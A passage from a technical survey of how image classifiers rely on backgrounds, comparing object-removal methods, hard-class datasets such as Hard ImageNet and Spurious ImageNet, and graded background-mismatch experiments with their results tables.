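Near the end, where the network averages its features over the whole picture, it averages only the visible cells.

Layer masking uses padding because many filters respond to edges. Suppose a filter subtracts each cell from the one on its left, and a row contains two 6s followed by two masked cells. If the masked cells hold zeros, the filter outputs 6 at the border, as if the picture had a sharp edge there. If padding copies the 6 into the masked cells, the filter outputs zero. In tests averaged over several ways of choosing what to remove, layer masking scored 56.0% with padding and 45.0% with zeros, while a grey fill scored 44.0%.

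Masking has to start at the first layer because, as Wang and Lu found, erasing a region in a late layer no longer removes its influence. Balasubramanian and Feizi masked only the first two blocks of the ResNet-50 and reached 51.0%, achieving more than half of the gain over grey fill.

Layer masking is not always the best choice. The next table gives accuracy after randomly removing 16 × 16 squares, averaged over all amounts of removal.

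| Network | Black | Grey | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 11.5% | 18.1% | 44.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 18.1% | 24.0% | 57.7% |
| ResNet-50 trained with grey patches | 65.1% | 72.3% | 60.5% |
| EfficientNet | 25.2% | 66.1% | 56.1% |

Some modern training recipes cover random parts of the training pictures with grey to stop networks from depending on any one part. EfficientNet and the ResNet-50 in the third row were trained this way, and for them grey works better than layer masking. Using black instead of grey lowers EfficientNet's score by 41 points.

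In Sehwag and colleagues' white-patch test, some of the more accurate networks may have done better only because they were more used to patches, which makes it harder to compare networks.

### What each remedy leaves open

Tiling, as on ImageNet-9, weakens both missingness bias and mask leakage, but the tiles come from the same photograph, so a picture of a boat gets extra water where the boat was. This could make the background stronger evidence for the class than it was in the original.

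Masking an object with a rectangle hides its outline but also removes some background, a trade-off that also appears in *Can masking background and object reduce static bias for zero-shot action recognition?* (2025), a study of videos. Using a box of the same size in every picture would also hide the object's size, but a small box leaves parts of large objects visible, and a large one removes much of the background around small objects. In a picture 224 pixels wide and high, a square of 112 pixels covers a quarter of the area and one of 160 pixels covers about half. The box's position can still reveal something about the class. Keeping the box in the same place prevents this but misses objects that are elsewhere.

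Retraining a network on masked pictures makes the fill familiar to it. Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on pictures with half of the squares blacked out, and its answers became much more stable when they removed squares in the test. But Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, object that a retrained network may still get information from the fill, because the shape and location of the filled region can reveal the class. The retrained network can also learn to use parts of the picture that the original network ignored, so its score then describes the data rather than the original network.

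The result depends on which holes the network trains on. If the holes have the shape of the object, the network learns both to tolerate the fill and to link holes with classes. With random holes, as in Jain and colleagues' experiment, it learns only to tolerate the fill. Even so, Balasubramanian and Feizi's ResNet-50 trained with grey patches seemed to use the shape of the mask for classes such as sunglasses and megalith.

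Token dropping works only in transformers and can remove only whole square patches of an image. Jain and colleagues drop every patch that the mask touches, which also removes a strip of background around the object. The remaining tokens keep their position codes, so the rough shape of the hole stays in the input. An ordinary transformer has not been trained on such gaps, but one trained on images with the objects dropped could learn to infer the class from their shape. Token dropping is therefore a good way to test an existing transformer, but it is riskier to train a new one this way to measure background signal.

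Layer masking requires access to the network's internal layers. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that, if the network already handles grey fill well, layer masking is less useful for classes such as pizza, crate and carbonara, where the object fills most of the picture and its outline does little to identify it.

Sridhar and colleagues' remedy adds a linear step that adjusts the network's final scores, leaving the picture and the network itself unchanged. They train the step so that its answer for an altered picture matches the network's original answer for the intact one. This consistently reduced missingness bias on their medical data. If the step were trained on pictures with the objects removed, however, it would learn to guess the object from the background, which is the ability being tested. Training it on random patches avoids this. With 1,000 classes, the full version has about a million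 adjustable numbers, so it also needs either a lot of data or a simpler form.

Inpainting produces the most natural pictures, but the generative model may redraw the object. Balasubramanian and Feizi give the example of a dog with its snout masked, where drawing a snout is the most likely way to complete the picture. Rong and colleagues saw their generative model add patterns to a dog's body that weren't in the original.

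In principle, a model that fills the removed region using only the visible pixels and the mask can't recover anything about the object that those don't already reveal. But it can turn a weak hint in the background into a clear picture of the object. A classifier that would have missed the hint may then recognise the generated object, in which case the test overstates how much the classifier relies on the background.

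Newer removal tools try to prevent the generative model from redrawing the removed object. *SmartEraser* (2025) includes the object in the model's input, so that the model can avoid drawing it again. The fill then depends on the object as well as the background and the mask, so it could contain traces of the object. *Mask Consistency Regularization in Object Removal* (2025) enlarges masks or changes their shape during training, so that the model depends less on the mask's outline. An experimenter could also enlarge the masks in the test, but this would remove some of the background near the object.

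### Ten networks under different fills

The fill can change accuracy by tens of points, but it may matter less for ranking networks. Meivar and Avidan (2026), in *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, tested this on ten networks in an image search task. Each network turned an object into a list of numbers, and a search program looked for the most similar object among about 845,000 others from MSCOCO. The search succeeded if the match belonged to the same category. They ran about 3,200 searches with the full picture, then repeated them with everything except the object replaced by grey, which is the reverse of a background-only test.

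With grey surroundings, the networks kept between 28% and 67% of their full-picture accuracy. Meivar and Avidan repeated the test with other fills and compared the resulting rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation with the grey ranking was 0.97 for black, 0.94 for blur and 0.92 for randomly shuffled pixels.

The percentages changed more than the rankings. Blurring raised the share of accuracy kept by two of the networks, DINOv2-G from 67% to 76.2% and DINOv3-L from 60% to 72.2%. Shuffling the pixels, which keeps every colour but destroys the layout, lowered the shares to 62.8% and 55.2%. Meivar and Avidan conclude that the blurred surroundings still showed the coarse layout of the scene, which fits Jain and colleagues' warning about blur.

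Grey surroundings also caused a characteristic error, much as black squares had led to mistaken crossword puzzle results. When a search failed only after the background was removed, the object's description had usually become more similar to those of objects photographed against plain backgrounds. About a third of these searches returned a kite, which people usually photograph against the sky.

Meivar and Avidan avoided artificial fills by pasting objects onto random real scenes, using a different collection of pictures. All ten networks lost accuracy, and eight lost at least as much as they did with a grey fill. The losses with grey therefore don't come only from its unnatural look. However, a random scene removes the original background but also adds misleading evidence.

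The rankings were stable partly because the ten networks differed so much. Blur and shuffling changed the share of accuracy each network kept by an average of about 5 points, while the best and worst networks were 39 points apart. Rankings can be much less stable in other tests. Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by deleting the most important pixels first and then by deleting the least important first. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.01 with a single fill colour and retraining, and 0.61 with the noisy linear fill. Each method made its own masks in that test, so differences in leakage between masks could change the order.

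The ranking of networks can also change if only some of them were trained with the fill. In Balasubramanian and Feizi's results, the ordinary ResNet-50 is slightly ahead of EfficientNet with layer masking (57.7% to 56.1%) but 42 percentage points behind with a grey fill.

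## Hard ImageNet: classes still recognised after the object is removed

When an object is cut out of an image, the network's prediction depends partly on the hole left behind. A less disruptive test keeps the object in place and adds random noise to either the object or its surroundings. If noise on the background reduces accuracy more than noise on the object, the network probably relies more on the background.

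### RIVAL10 and relative foreground sensitivity

This test needs an outline of the object in every picture. For *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022), Moayeri, Pope and colleagues paid online workers to outline the objects in about 26,000 ImageNet pictures. The resulting dataset, RIVAL10, has ten classes (bird, car, cat, deer, dog, equine, frog, plane, ship and truck), each made from two ImageNet classes. Workers had to match reference outlines closely before they could start, and the researchers checked the quality of their work by mixing in pictures with known outlines.

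The experiment adds an independent random number to every pixel value in the chosen region. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the noise had seven strengths, with standard deviations from 0.12 to 0.82. Let a_fg be a network's accuracy with noise on the object, a_bg its accuracy with noise on the background, and ā the average of the two. Relative foreground sensitivity is then

RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā))

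The numerator is the gap between the two accuracies. The denominator is the largest gap possible given their average, since accuracy must lie between 0 and 100%. RFS therefore ranges from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background does.

A network that scores 90% with noisy backgrounds and 60% with noisy objects averages 75%. The largest possible gap at that average is 50 points (100% and 50%), so its RFS is 0.30/0.50 = 0.6. A second network that scores 65% and 35% has the same 30-point gap, but its average of 50% would allow a gap of 100 points, so its RFS is only 0.3. This scaling allows comparison between networks that withstand noise to different degrees, but it also magnifies small differences near the top of the scale. A network with accuracies of 99% and 97% has an RFS of 0.5, even though the noise hardly affects it.

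Moayeri, Pope and colleagues gave each pretrained network a new final layer for the ten classes, and all exceeded 90% accuracy on unaltered pictures. Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest RFS, which agrees with their larger BG-gaps on ImageNet-9. Vision transformers became relatively more sensitive to the object as the noise grew stronger, while ResNets stayed about the same. DeiT, a family of transformers trained on ImageNet alone with heavily altered pictures, had a much lower RFS than transformers trained on the larger ImageNet-21k. The researchers suspect the alterations lowered DeiT's RFS, but the training data also differed.

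The results also depended heavily on the class. For ships and birds, noise on the background often did more harm than noise on the object. Heat maps of the pixels that influenced the answer highlighted water and coasts for ships, and twigs, branches and bird feeders for birds.

Adding equal noise to every pixel puts more total noise into a larger region, so the researchers repeated the test with the total held equal and got similar results. The heat maps overlapped the objects about equally in all the networks, even those with very different RFS, so the two methods would rank the networks differently.

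### How the 15 classes were chosen

RIVAL10 has fairly typical classes, whereas *Hard ImageNet* (Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, 2022) collects ImageNet classes for which a network seemed not to rely on the object. It builds on Salient ImageNet, an earlier study of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which computes each class score as a weighted sum of the features in its second-to-last layer. For each class, people judged whether each of the five features that contributed most to the score responded to the object or to something else. Of the 5,000 judgements, 87.4% were "object". All five features responded to something else in only 15 classes.

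Seven of the 15 classes come from sport (ski, dog sled, volleyball, hockey puck, baseball player, balance beam and the gymnast's horizontal bar). Five are worn (snorkel, sunglasses, miniskirt, seat belt and swimming cap), and the rest are patio, howler monkey and the space bar of a keyboard. For dog sled, the five features picked out dogs and trees. Both count as background because the label names only the sled, although the dogs are not background in the usual sense.

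Hard ImageNet has 19,097 training pictures and 750 test pictures with hand-drawn outlines. Five workers outlined the object in each test picture, and a majority vote decided which pixels belonged to it. The classes were selected as extreme cases, so results on them don't show how strongly networks rely on backgrounds across ImageNet. The network used to select them was also of a kind that tends to rely more on backgrounds, but Moayeri, Singla and Feizi ran their tests on ordinarily trained networks.

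### Accuracy with the object removed

The Hard ImageNet paper removed objects in three ways: painting the outlined object grey, painting its bounding box grey, and tiling the box with neighbouring background. If a picture had several objects of the class, each was masked separately to keep as much background as possible. The table gives top-1 accuracy for two networks, each with a new final layer for the 15 classes. Chance accuracy is 6.7%.

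| Network | Full pictures | Grey outline | Grey box | Tiled box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Small | 96.79% | 84.22% | 80.48% | 81.15% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.25% | 75.94% | 69.39% | 67.38% |

DeiT-Small still predicts the removed object's class in more than 80% of the images. Scores are highest when the object's outline is filled with grey, as expected, since this fill keeps the object's shape and the most background. DeiT's two box scores differ by five images.

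Testing the same networks with all 1,000 ImageNet labels is stricter, because they can predict "alp" when the skis are missing. DeiT-Small without the new layer still predicted the removed object's class more than half the time with every fill, several times the rate on RIVAL10's pictures. The following results are for four other networks, also with 1,000 labels.

| Network | Hard ImageNet, full | Hard ImageNet, tiled box | RIVAL10, full | RIVAL10, tiled box |
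|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | 80.59% | 59.30% | 86.96% | 18.50% |
| ConViT | 79.92% | 55.93% | 85.74% | 16.68% |
| VGG-16 | 71.83% | 42.86% | 76.74% | 3.44% |
| DenseNet-161 | 57.68% | 29.65% | 78.67% | 2.73% |

After the object was removed, the networks kept between 51% and 74% of their accuracy on Hard ImageNet but only 3% to 21% on RIVAL10. Both comparisons use the same list of labels, so chance is 0.1% in both. In case accuracy was too crude a measure, the researchers also averaged the probability that the networks gave to the removed class, and found the same contrast.

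These classes could account for a noticeable part of the low scores on ImageNet as a whole. If a network is right on 30% to 60% of the pictures in 15 of the 1,000 classes, those classes add 0.45 to 0.9 percentage points to its overall score. In Sehwag and colleagues' white-patch test, the weakest network scored 0.89% overall, but that test left out the smallest objects and so probably many pictures of pucks and snorkels.

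### Training on the backgrounds alone

A network trained only on the backgrounds of Hard ImageNet does as well as one trained on full pictures. In *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2024) trained separate copies of a ConvNeXt V2 network on full pictures, on crops of the object, and on pictures with the object masked out along its outline. They also collected two test sets, one with 226 unusual combinations of object and background, such as a volleyball on snow, and one with 99 nearly constant backgrounds.

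| Network trained on | Original test set | Unusual backgrounds | Constant backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pictures | 97.33% | 81.33% | 90.51% |
| Cropped objects | 97.79% | 85.93% | 90.10% |
| Backgrounds | 97.84% | 79.73% | 73.94% |

The 97.84% does not measure background signal alone. A constant background should give almost no information about the class, yet the background network still scores 73.94% on pictures with one. Some of these pictures contain related objects, such as the diving mask next to a snorkel, but much of the score must come from the shape of the hole. The researchers note that the mask reveals the object's shape and location. SigLIP2, a vision-language model that they did not train on these classes, also lost less than two points when they removed the objects from the original test set.

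The reverse test, keeping the object and cutting away its surroundings, is harder to interpret. In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (2025), the same three researchers used a program to find the likely object and cropped the picture to it. With a smaller ConvNeXt V2 that has 1,000 labels, accuracy fell by 4.93 points on Hard ImageNet (81.33% to 76.40%) but only 0.12 on ImageNet's ordinary test set. They attribute the loss to the program often failing to find the right object. When they told it what to look for, accuracy rose by 0.8 to 4.1 points, depending on the method. The loss therefore came mostly from failing to locate small objects, and it doesn't prove that the network needs the background.

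### Noise and heat maps on the hard classes

On Hard ImageNet, RFS was much lower than on RIVAL10 and often negative. For the two networks with 15 labels, it was about −0.2 at the weaker of two noise strengths and −0.3 at the stronger, so noise on the background did more harm than noise on the object. Object size accounts for some of this. When every pixel gets the same amount of noise, adding it to an ice rink damages far more of the picture than adding it to the hockey puck. When the object and background got the same total amount of noise and the noise was weak, the networks had about the same RFS on both datasets.

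The heat maps also highlighted dogs, hockey sticks, legs and the keys around the space bar instead of the objects. Moayeri, Singla and Feizi measured the overlap between each heat map and the object's outline by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. The overlap was 20.9% for DeiT-Small and 18.4% for ResNet-50, lower than on RIVAL10. Small objects lower this measure even when the heat map highlights the right place. ResNet-50's heat map has a grid of 7 × 7 cells, each 32 pixels wide in a standard picture, so a puck 16 pixels wide fills at most a quarter of one highlighted cell.

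In transformers, a highlighted background region can also hold information that came from the object. In Karjauv's cell-by-cell test, two transformer-based classifiers predicted the correct class for at least one background cell in about 90% of unmodified pictures. That rate fell steeply once the object was covered, because the networks had spread information about the object across the picture. Removing the object prevents this, so the accuracies above are stronger evidence of background reliance than the heat maps.

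### Small objects near the edge

Hard ImageNet objects are smaller than RIVAL10 objects and often lie away from the centre. Some are small, like pucks, some are long and thin, like skis, and others appear with something larger, as a balance beam does with a gymnast. Removing such an object leaves nearly the whole picture intact.

Test pictures are usually resized and cropped to a central square, which makes this worse. RIVAL10 objects lose at most a quarter of their area to the crop, but some Hard ImageNet objects lose most of theirs or are cropped out entirely. A few of the "full" pictures therefore contain no object even before removal, and a network that gets them right must already be using the surroundings. These pictures also make the drop after removal look smaller.

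Object size and position don't explain every class that is still recognised. Howler monkeys and baseball players are fairly large and central, but the researchers suggest that their backgrounds, dense foliage and the grass and dirt of a baseball field, are easy to recognise. Patios fill much of the frame, but usually contain patio furniture.

Hard ImageNet also ranks the training pictures in each class by how strongly they activate the five misleading features. Networks were much less accurate on the lowest-ranked pictures, such as skis without snow or a skier and snorkels without water or people. These photographs are unedited, so the lower accuracy doesn't come from a mask, although unusual photographs may be harder for other reasons too.

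### Retraining the final layer

Moayeri, Singla and Feizi tried two remedies that change only the network's final layer. Core risk minimisation (CoRM) adds noise to the backgrounds of half the training pictures and penalises sensitivity to background pixels. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) trains the final layer on a balanced set, here the 100 highest-ranked and 100 lowest-ranked pictures of each class.

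| Network and method | Full pictures | Grey box | RFS, weaker noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Small, ordinary | 96.79% | 80.48% | −0.19 |
| DeiT-Small, CoRM | 96.39% | 78.74% | 0.02 |
| DeiT-Small, DFR | 96.66% | 77.01% | −0.20 |
| DeiT-Small, both | 96.52% | 77.01% | −0.10 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 94.25% | 69.39% | −0.18 |
| ResNet-50, CoRM | 92.91% | 69.12% | −0.08 |
| ResNet-50, DFR | 94.39% | 67.51% | −0.27 |
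| ResNet-50, both | 91.31% | 63.64% | −0.23 |

The table supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that the methods can considerably reduce reliance on misleading features. Lower accuracy with the object removed is better here, and the largest drop was 5.8 points, for the ResNet-50 with both methods, which also lost 2.9 points on full pictures. CoRM improved RFS, as expected of a method that trains on noisy backgrounds, but barely changed the ResNet-50's accuracy with the object removed. DFR made the ResNet-50's RFS worse. Every version still named the missing object in more than 60% of pictures. Because all the earlier layers stayed fixed, the models may have lacked the features needed to recognise a ski by itself.

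### Photographs that show only the cue

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, built a test set called Spurious ImageNet from photographs that don't contain the object, such as a bird feeder with no bird. They did this to avoid both the work of drawing outlines and the distortions that masks cause.

To find the cues, they split each class score of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 into the products of each feature and its weight for the class, which add up to the score apart from a constant. They then grouped these products into components using principal component analysis, a method that finds the main ways in which data vary. One component of the hummingbird score responded to feeders, which are visible in 15% of the class's training pictures. For each component, a program altered a plain grey picture to make the component respond strongly. If the altered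 picture showed a feeder but no bird, and the network classified it as a hummingbird with high confidence, the feeder alone was enough to trigger the label. One person spent about 13 hours checking ten components for each of the 1,000 classes, and a second person reviewed the cues found. The two agreed on 322 cues in 233 classes.

The researchers then searched the nine million photographs in OpenImages for pictures that activate these components. For each of 100 classes, they kept 75 photographs that two people agreed showed the cue but not the object. The cues include graffiti for freight cars, eucalyptus for koalas and water jets for fireboats. Some pictures show a bee on a feeder, and the networks classify them as "hummingbird" although "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

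The score for each class is the chance that a randomly chosen test picture of the real object gets a higher probability for that class than a randomly chosen picture of the cue. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. The table shows averages over the 100 classes.

| Network | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarial | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 |
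| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 82.8% | 0.748 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.2% | 0.851 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| EVA-G | larger mixed collection, then ImageNet | 89.8% | 0.919 |

Pretraining on ImageNet-21k reduces the effect, probably because that dataset has separate labels for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, so networks don't learn them only as cues for other classes. This fits the idea that training on ImageNet's extra 630 classes makes networks less dependent on backgrounds in ImageNet-9. Some classes, such as flagpole and bookshop, remain strongly affected.

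Neuhaus and colleagues kept a photograph only if at least two of four chosen classifiers got it wrong, so the averages don't measure how often networks make these mistakes. This selection probably also puts those four classifiers, and similar networks, at a disadvantage. The score depends only on how a network ranks images by confidence, so a network can score well and still label most feeders as hummingbirds, as long as it is more confident about real hummingbirds.

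Their remedy, SpuFix, subtracts a cue's contribution from the class score whenever that contribution is positive. It needs no retraining and can be transferred to other networks by finding the matching direction in their features. It raised the adversarial ResNet-50's score from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 points. Some of the new errors are on balance beam and hockey puck images where the central crop had cut off the object, so the network's earlier correct answers had relied on other cues. For ConvNeXt-L trained on ImageNet alone, the score rose only from 0.803 to 0.819, with no loss of accuracy. *SpurLens* (2025) reuses the 100 classes to look for misleading cues in multimodal models.

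### Varying size, position and background separately

In natural photographs, small objects, odd positions and strong backgrounds tend to occur together. *Corner Cases* separates these factors with a synthetic dataset, Hard-Spurious-ImageNet. The researchers first removed the objects from ImageNet's test pictures by inpainting and classified the resulting images. Classes with smaller, less central objects tended to keep higher accuracy, which agrees with the Hard ImageNet results, but the correlation was weak.

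They then cropped each object to its bounding box and pasted it onto an inpainted background, either its own or a random one. The box was 56, 84 or 112 pixels wide in a 224-pixel-wide picture, covering between a sixteenth and a quarter of the area, and was placed in the centre or the top right corner. These are the results for ConvNeXt-Base, which scores 85.86% on ordinary pictures.

| Box width | Centre, own background | Centre, random | Corner, own background | Corner, random |
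|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 pixels | 59.62% | 20.15% | 50.14% | 14.98% |
| 84 pixels | 74.42% | 50.81% | 70.05% | 46.47% |
| 112 pixels | 79.82% | 67.43% | 76.54% | 60.92% |

When the object is in the centre, a random background lowers accuracy by 12 points at the largest object size and 39 at the smallest. Shrinking an object also destroys detail, but this happens with both kinds of background, so the widening gap must come from the background's growing influence. Position has much less effect on the gap. Moving the object to a corner lowers accuracy with both kinds of background, but the gap between them is still 16 points at the largest size and 35 at the smallest.

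The second version of the dataset uses the strongest backgrounds the researchers could find, taken from classes that a network still recognised after inpainting, such as geyser, canoe and potter's wheel. Two of these classes, snorkel and volleyball, are also in Hard ImageNet, which chose its classes by a different method. The objects are nine dog breeds and a box turtle, which networks recognise mainly by the animal itself. On these backgrounds, ConvNeXt-Base scored 45.4% when the largest objects were in the centre and 17.0% when they were in the corner. Position therefore matters when the background is strong enough, though less for a ResNet-50, which scored 35.6% and 28.6%.

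Modern training recipes, which mix, crop and erase parts of pictures, raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary pictures from 76.13% to 80.33%, but lowered it from 46.57% to 36.40% on pictures with the largest corner objects and random backgrounds.

Retraining on the composites helped much more. A ResNet-50 fine-tuned on equal numbers of pictures from all 12 combinations scored 75.34% on the largest central objects with random backgrounds, less than 2 points below its score with their own backgrounds. At the smallest size, the gap was almost 8 points. The researchers built the training and test composites from different photographs but in the same way, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with composites, as with the ImageNet-9 network trained on random backgrounds.

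## Inpainted backgrounds and graded mismatch: ImageNet-OOC1k

A random background may suit an object fairly well or not at all, and tests that compare matching backgrounds with random ones average over these cases. Bersch and colleagues built ImageNet-OOC1k to measure how accuracy changes as the background becomes less like the object's usual surroundings. Liao and Chen (2025), in *Background Invariance Testing According to Semantic Proximity*, had also proposed testing classifiers on backgrounds chosen by semantic similarity.

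### Building the backgrounds and the scale

The pictures come from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with traced object outlines. Fully automatic inpainting often repeated textures, drew implausible structures or left parts of the object behind. A person therefore selected the region to remove from each picture, ran an inpainting model called MAT, retried poor results and kept only the backgrounds that passed inspection. This produced 1,137 backgrounds, of which 558 show nature, such as fields and rivers, 533 show human surroundings, such as roads and tables, and 46 fit neither group. ImageNet-S also supplied 12,321 objects from 918 classes, cut out along their outlines. The inspection probably favoured pictures whose objects were easy to remove.

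For the main test, the researchers took 260 backgrounds, ten from each of 26 types of scene, and pasted up to four objects of every class onto each one, making 953,862 composites. They placed the objects at random positions, and each covered about a tenth of the picture on average.

To measure how closely an object and a background are related, the researchers used the classifiers themselves. Each class score is a weighted sum of the picture's features, so two classes whose rows of weights point in nearly the same direction tend to score high on the same pictures. Bersch and colleagues define the distance between classes i and j as one minus the cosine of the angle between their rows:

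D(i, j) = 1 − (uᵢ · uⱼ) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖uⱼ‖)

Here uᵢ is the row for class i, the dot means multiplying the two rows number by number and adding the products, and ‖uᵢ‖ is the row's Euclidean length. For example, with two features, the rows (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, so their distance is 0.04. The rows (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are at right angles, so their distance is 1.

The researchers computed these distances for five vision transformers and five convolutional networks. They put the ten sets of distances on a common scale, averaged them and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1. Each background then has a ranking of classes by distance from the object it originally contained. On this scale, hens are close to other birds, holsters to weapons, and coral reefs to sea creatures.

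### What the classifiers guess from inpainted backgrounds

The study tested 35 classifiers pretrained on ordinary pictures, including CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures and classifies a picture by comparing it with the name of each class. On the backgrounds alone, six representative classifiers named the removed object 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% by chance. The best of the 35 had the correct class among its top five guesses about 40% of the time, compared with 0.5% by chance. The BEiT family of transformers and ConvNeXt did best, while CLIP and the older convolutional networks did worse.

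The 13.3% should be compared with the ordinary AlexNet's 3.83%, not with the 14.41% from the 2016 experiment, which came from an AlexNet trained on blanked pictures, unlike the networks tested here. Inpainting probably explains part of the increase, because it leaves no conspicuous patch, but better networks and hand-picked backgrounds must account for some of it too.

Even the wrong answers contained information about the object. About 25.5% of them fell among the 25 classes nearest to the true one. When the researchers shuffled the true labels among the backgrounds 1,000 times and kept the classifiers' answers fixed, the share averaged 2.86%, so the real share was 8.9 times what would be expected by chance. The ratio was between 7.2 and 10.9 for every classifier.

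Part of this clustering may occur because classifiers name the scenery. For an underwater picture with its fish removed, "coral reef" counts as close to the truth on this scale, although it only describes what is still visible. The 8.9 figure is therefore good evidence that backgrounds narrow down the answer, but weaker evidence that classifiers infer which object is missing.

### Accuracy as object and background grow apart

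The classifiers scored 12 to 16 points lower on object-only images than on the original pictures. The researchers put each object on black, on white and on 1/f noise, a random pattern in which coarse variations are stronger than fine ones. The choice of fill made little difference, but all three leave the object with a hard cut edge. The drop is about the same size as the 13.3% from backgrounds alone, but this may be a coincidence, since many pictures can be recognised from either the object or the background.

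On the composites, accuracy fell steadily as the distance between the object and the background's original class increased. It was on average 14.5 points lower for the 25 most distant classes than for the 25 nearest, with a range of 9 to 19 points across classifiers. All 35 classifiers, including CLIP, showed the decline, in top-5 accuracy as well. A straight line fitted to the median classifier drops by 0.93 points per 100 ranks, or about 9 points over the whole scale. That is less than the 14.5-point average gap, so the real curves must be steeper near one or both ends than in the middle.

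These figures are not BG-gaps, because a random background will usually fall somewhere in the middle of this scale and lower accuracy by less than the full drop from one end to the other.

The decline is also an average over backgrounds, and many individual backgrounds do not follow it. Bersch and colleagues calculated Spearman's rank correlation between distance and accuracy for each of the 260 backgrounds. The correlation was −0.5 or lower for 129 of them. It was positive for 76, meaning that accuracy tended to rise as objects became less related to the scene. Nature scenes mostly showed the decline, while human surroundings more often showed the reverse. The researchers hypothesise that a river creates stronger expectations than a living room, where almost any object might appear.

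### Checking the decline

Accuracy could fall with distance for reasons unrelated to meaning, for example if the objects at the far end were smaller or closer to the edge of the picture. Bersch and colleagues correlated 18 properties of the composites, including position, size and outline complexity, with the distance rank. The strongest correlation was only 0.027. They then fitted a regression for each classifier to predict whether its answer is correct, adding controls step by step. The table gives the median slope over the 35 classifiers.

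| What the regression accounts for | Points of accuracy per 100 ranks |
|---|---|
| Distance rank only | −0.93 |
| Also position and size | −0.98 |
| Also differences between backgrounds | −0.98 |
| Also differences between individual cut-outs | −0.61 |
| Object-only accuracy in place of the last control | −0.78 |

The slope stayed clearly negative for every classifier at every step, but controlling for individual cut-outs removed about a third of it. Although every background was paired with the same classes, the rank depends on the background's original class, and some kinds of object are far from most of the others. If these objects are also harder to recognise on any background, accuracy will fall with distance even when the background has no effect. With all the controls, the average drop from one end of the scale to the other is 9.9 points instead of 14.5, and the smaller figure is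 the better estimate of the effect of mismatch.

The edges of the pasted objects seem to matter very little. On a separate sample of 30,000 composites, the researchers measured the jumps in brightness and colour at each object's border. Adding these to the regression changed the slope from −0.585 to −0.583. An object from a distant class may still fit the scene badly in other ways, such as lighting or camera angle, and the study can't fully separate that kind of misfit from a mismatch of meaning.

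Circularity is a more serious worry, because eight of the 35 classifiers helped define the scale used to test them. Those eight lost 15.4 points on average. Six classifiers of the same families that had not contributed lost 17.2, and 21 from unrelated families lost 13.3, so contributing to the scale does not explain the decline. Classifiers also declined about as much on scales built from other networks' weights as on their own. ResNet-101 was an apparent exception, dropping 24.3 points on its own scale and 10.9 on the others, but the other 34 classifiers also dropped 20.5 points on ResNet-101's scale.

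The researchers then built scales from three networks that had learned from images without labels (DINOv1, DINOv2 and MAE), after training a new final layer on ImageNet labels for each. Accuracy fell by 8.1, 10.2 and 12.5 points on these scales. They also tried three measures of distance that use no classifier weights: the similarity between example images of two classes, the similarity between class names according to CLIP's text encoder, and the number of steps between classes in WordNet. On all three, average accuracy instead fell and then rose again, and with image similarity it ended about 2 points higher than it began.

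The decline therefore depends on distance as image classifiers learn it, for which "semantic" is a rather broad word. This is to be expected, because a background that contains features of ducks raises the score of "duck" and also the scores of classes with similar weights. The background therefore gives some help in classifying objects from those similar classes but none for objects from distant classes. The results fit this explanation well, but we can't tell from them whether people would find the same combinations increasingly strange.

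### Errors in which the patches still name the object

A classifier might miss an object on a strange background because it never detects the object, or because it detects the object but doesn't use the evidence. To distinguish these cases, Bersch and colleagues examined ViT-B/16, a medium-sized vision transformer, on 75,000 of the composites. They applied the network's final layer to each of the 196 patches separately, a technique called the logit lens, which is similar to Karjauv's cell-by-cell test.

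They call an error "found but lost" if the network's answer is wrong although at least 20 patches predict the correct class. These cases made up 14.1% of the composites and, since the network's accuracy was 57.2%, about a third of its errors. In 98.7% of them, the correct class was among the network's top five predictions, usually in second place. This was true of only 37% of the remaining errors, where few patches predicted the object's class. In the network's last layer, the patches in found-but-lost cases moved further towards the object's class, while the CLS token, which produces the answer, moved away from it.

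An average object covers only about 20 patches, but in clearly correct cases about 142 patches predicted its class by the end, because the layers pass information across the picture. In found-but-lost cases only about 54 did, so the evidence had started to spread but stopped before it dominated. These errors became only modestly more common with distance. Most of the decline came from composites in which the network hardly detected the object at all.

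If the correct answer is often in second place, a simple rule might rescue it. The researchers' rule swaps the top two classes when three conditions hold:

- **Compactness.** The patches naming the second class lie closer together than those naming the first, by more than one patch width on average.
- **A close decision.** The scores of the two classes differ by less than 1.
- **Different classes.** The distance between the two classes is more than 0.5, which prevents swaps between, say, two similar dogs.

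The rule corrected 4,277 found-but-lost errors and 428 others but made 456 correct answers wrong, for a net gain of 5.7 points. A looser rule without the third condition gained 6.5 points but made 1,574 correct answers wrong. The researchers chose the thresholds on the same images they used to measure the gain, which inflates the measured gain. Without retuning, the rule helped four other transformers much less.

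| Transformer | Accuracy on composites | Found but lost | Gain from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 57.2% | 14.1% | 5.7 points |
| ViT-L/16 | 58.7% | 8.2% | 1.1 points |
| DeiT-B/16 | 52.5% | 8.3% | 1.9 points |
| ViT-S/16 | 46.3% | 5.7% | 0.9 points |
| ViT-RelPos-B/16 | 51.9% | 14.9% | 1.9 points |

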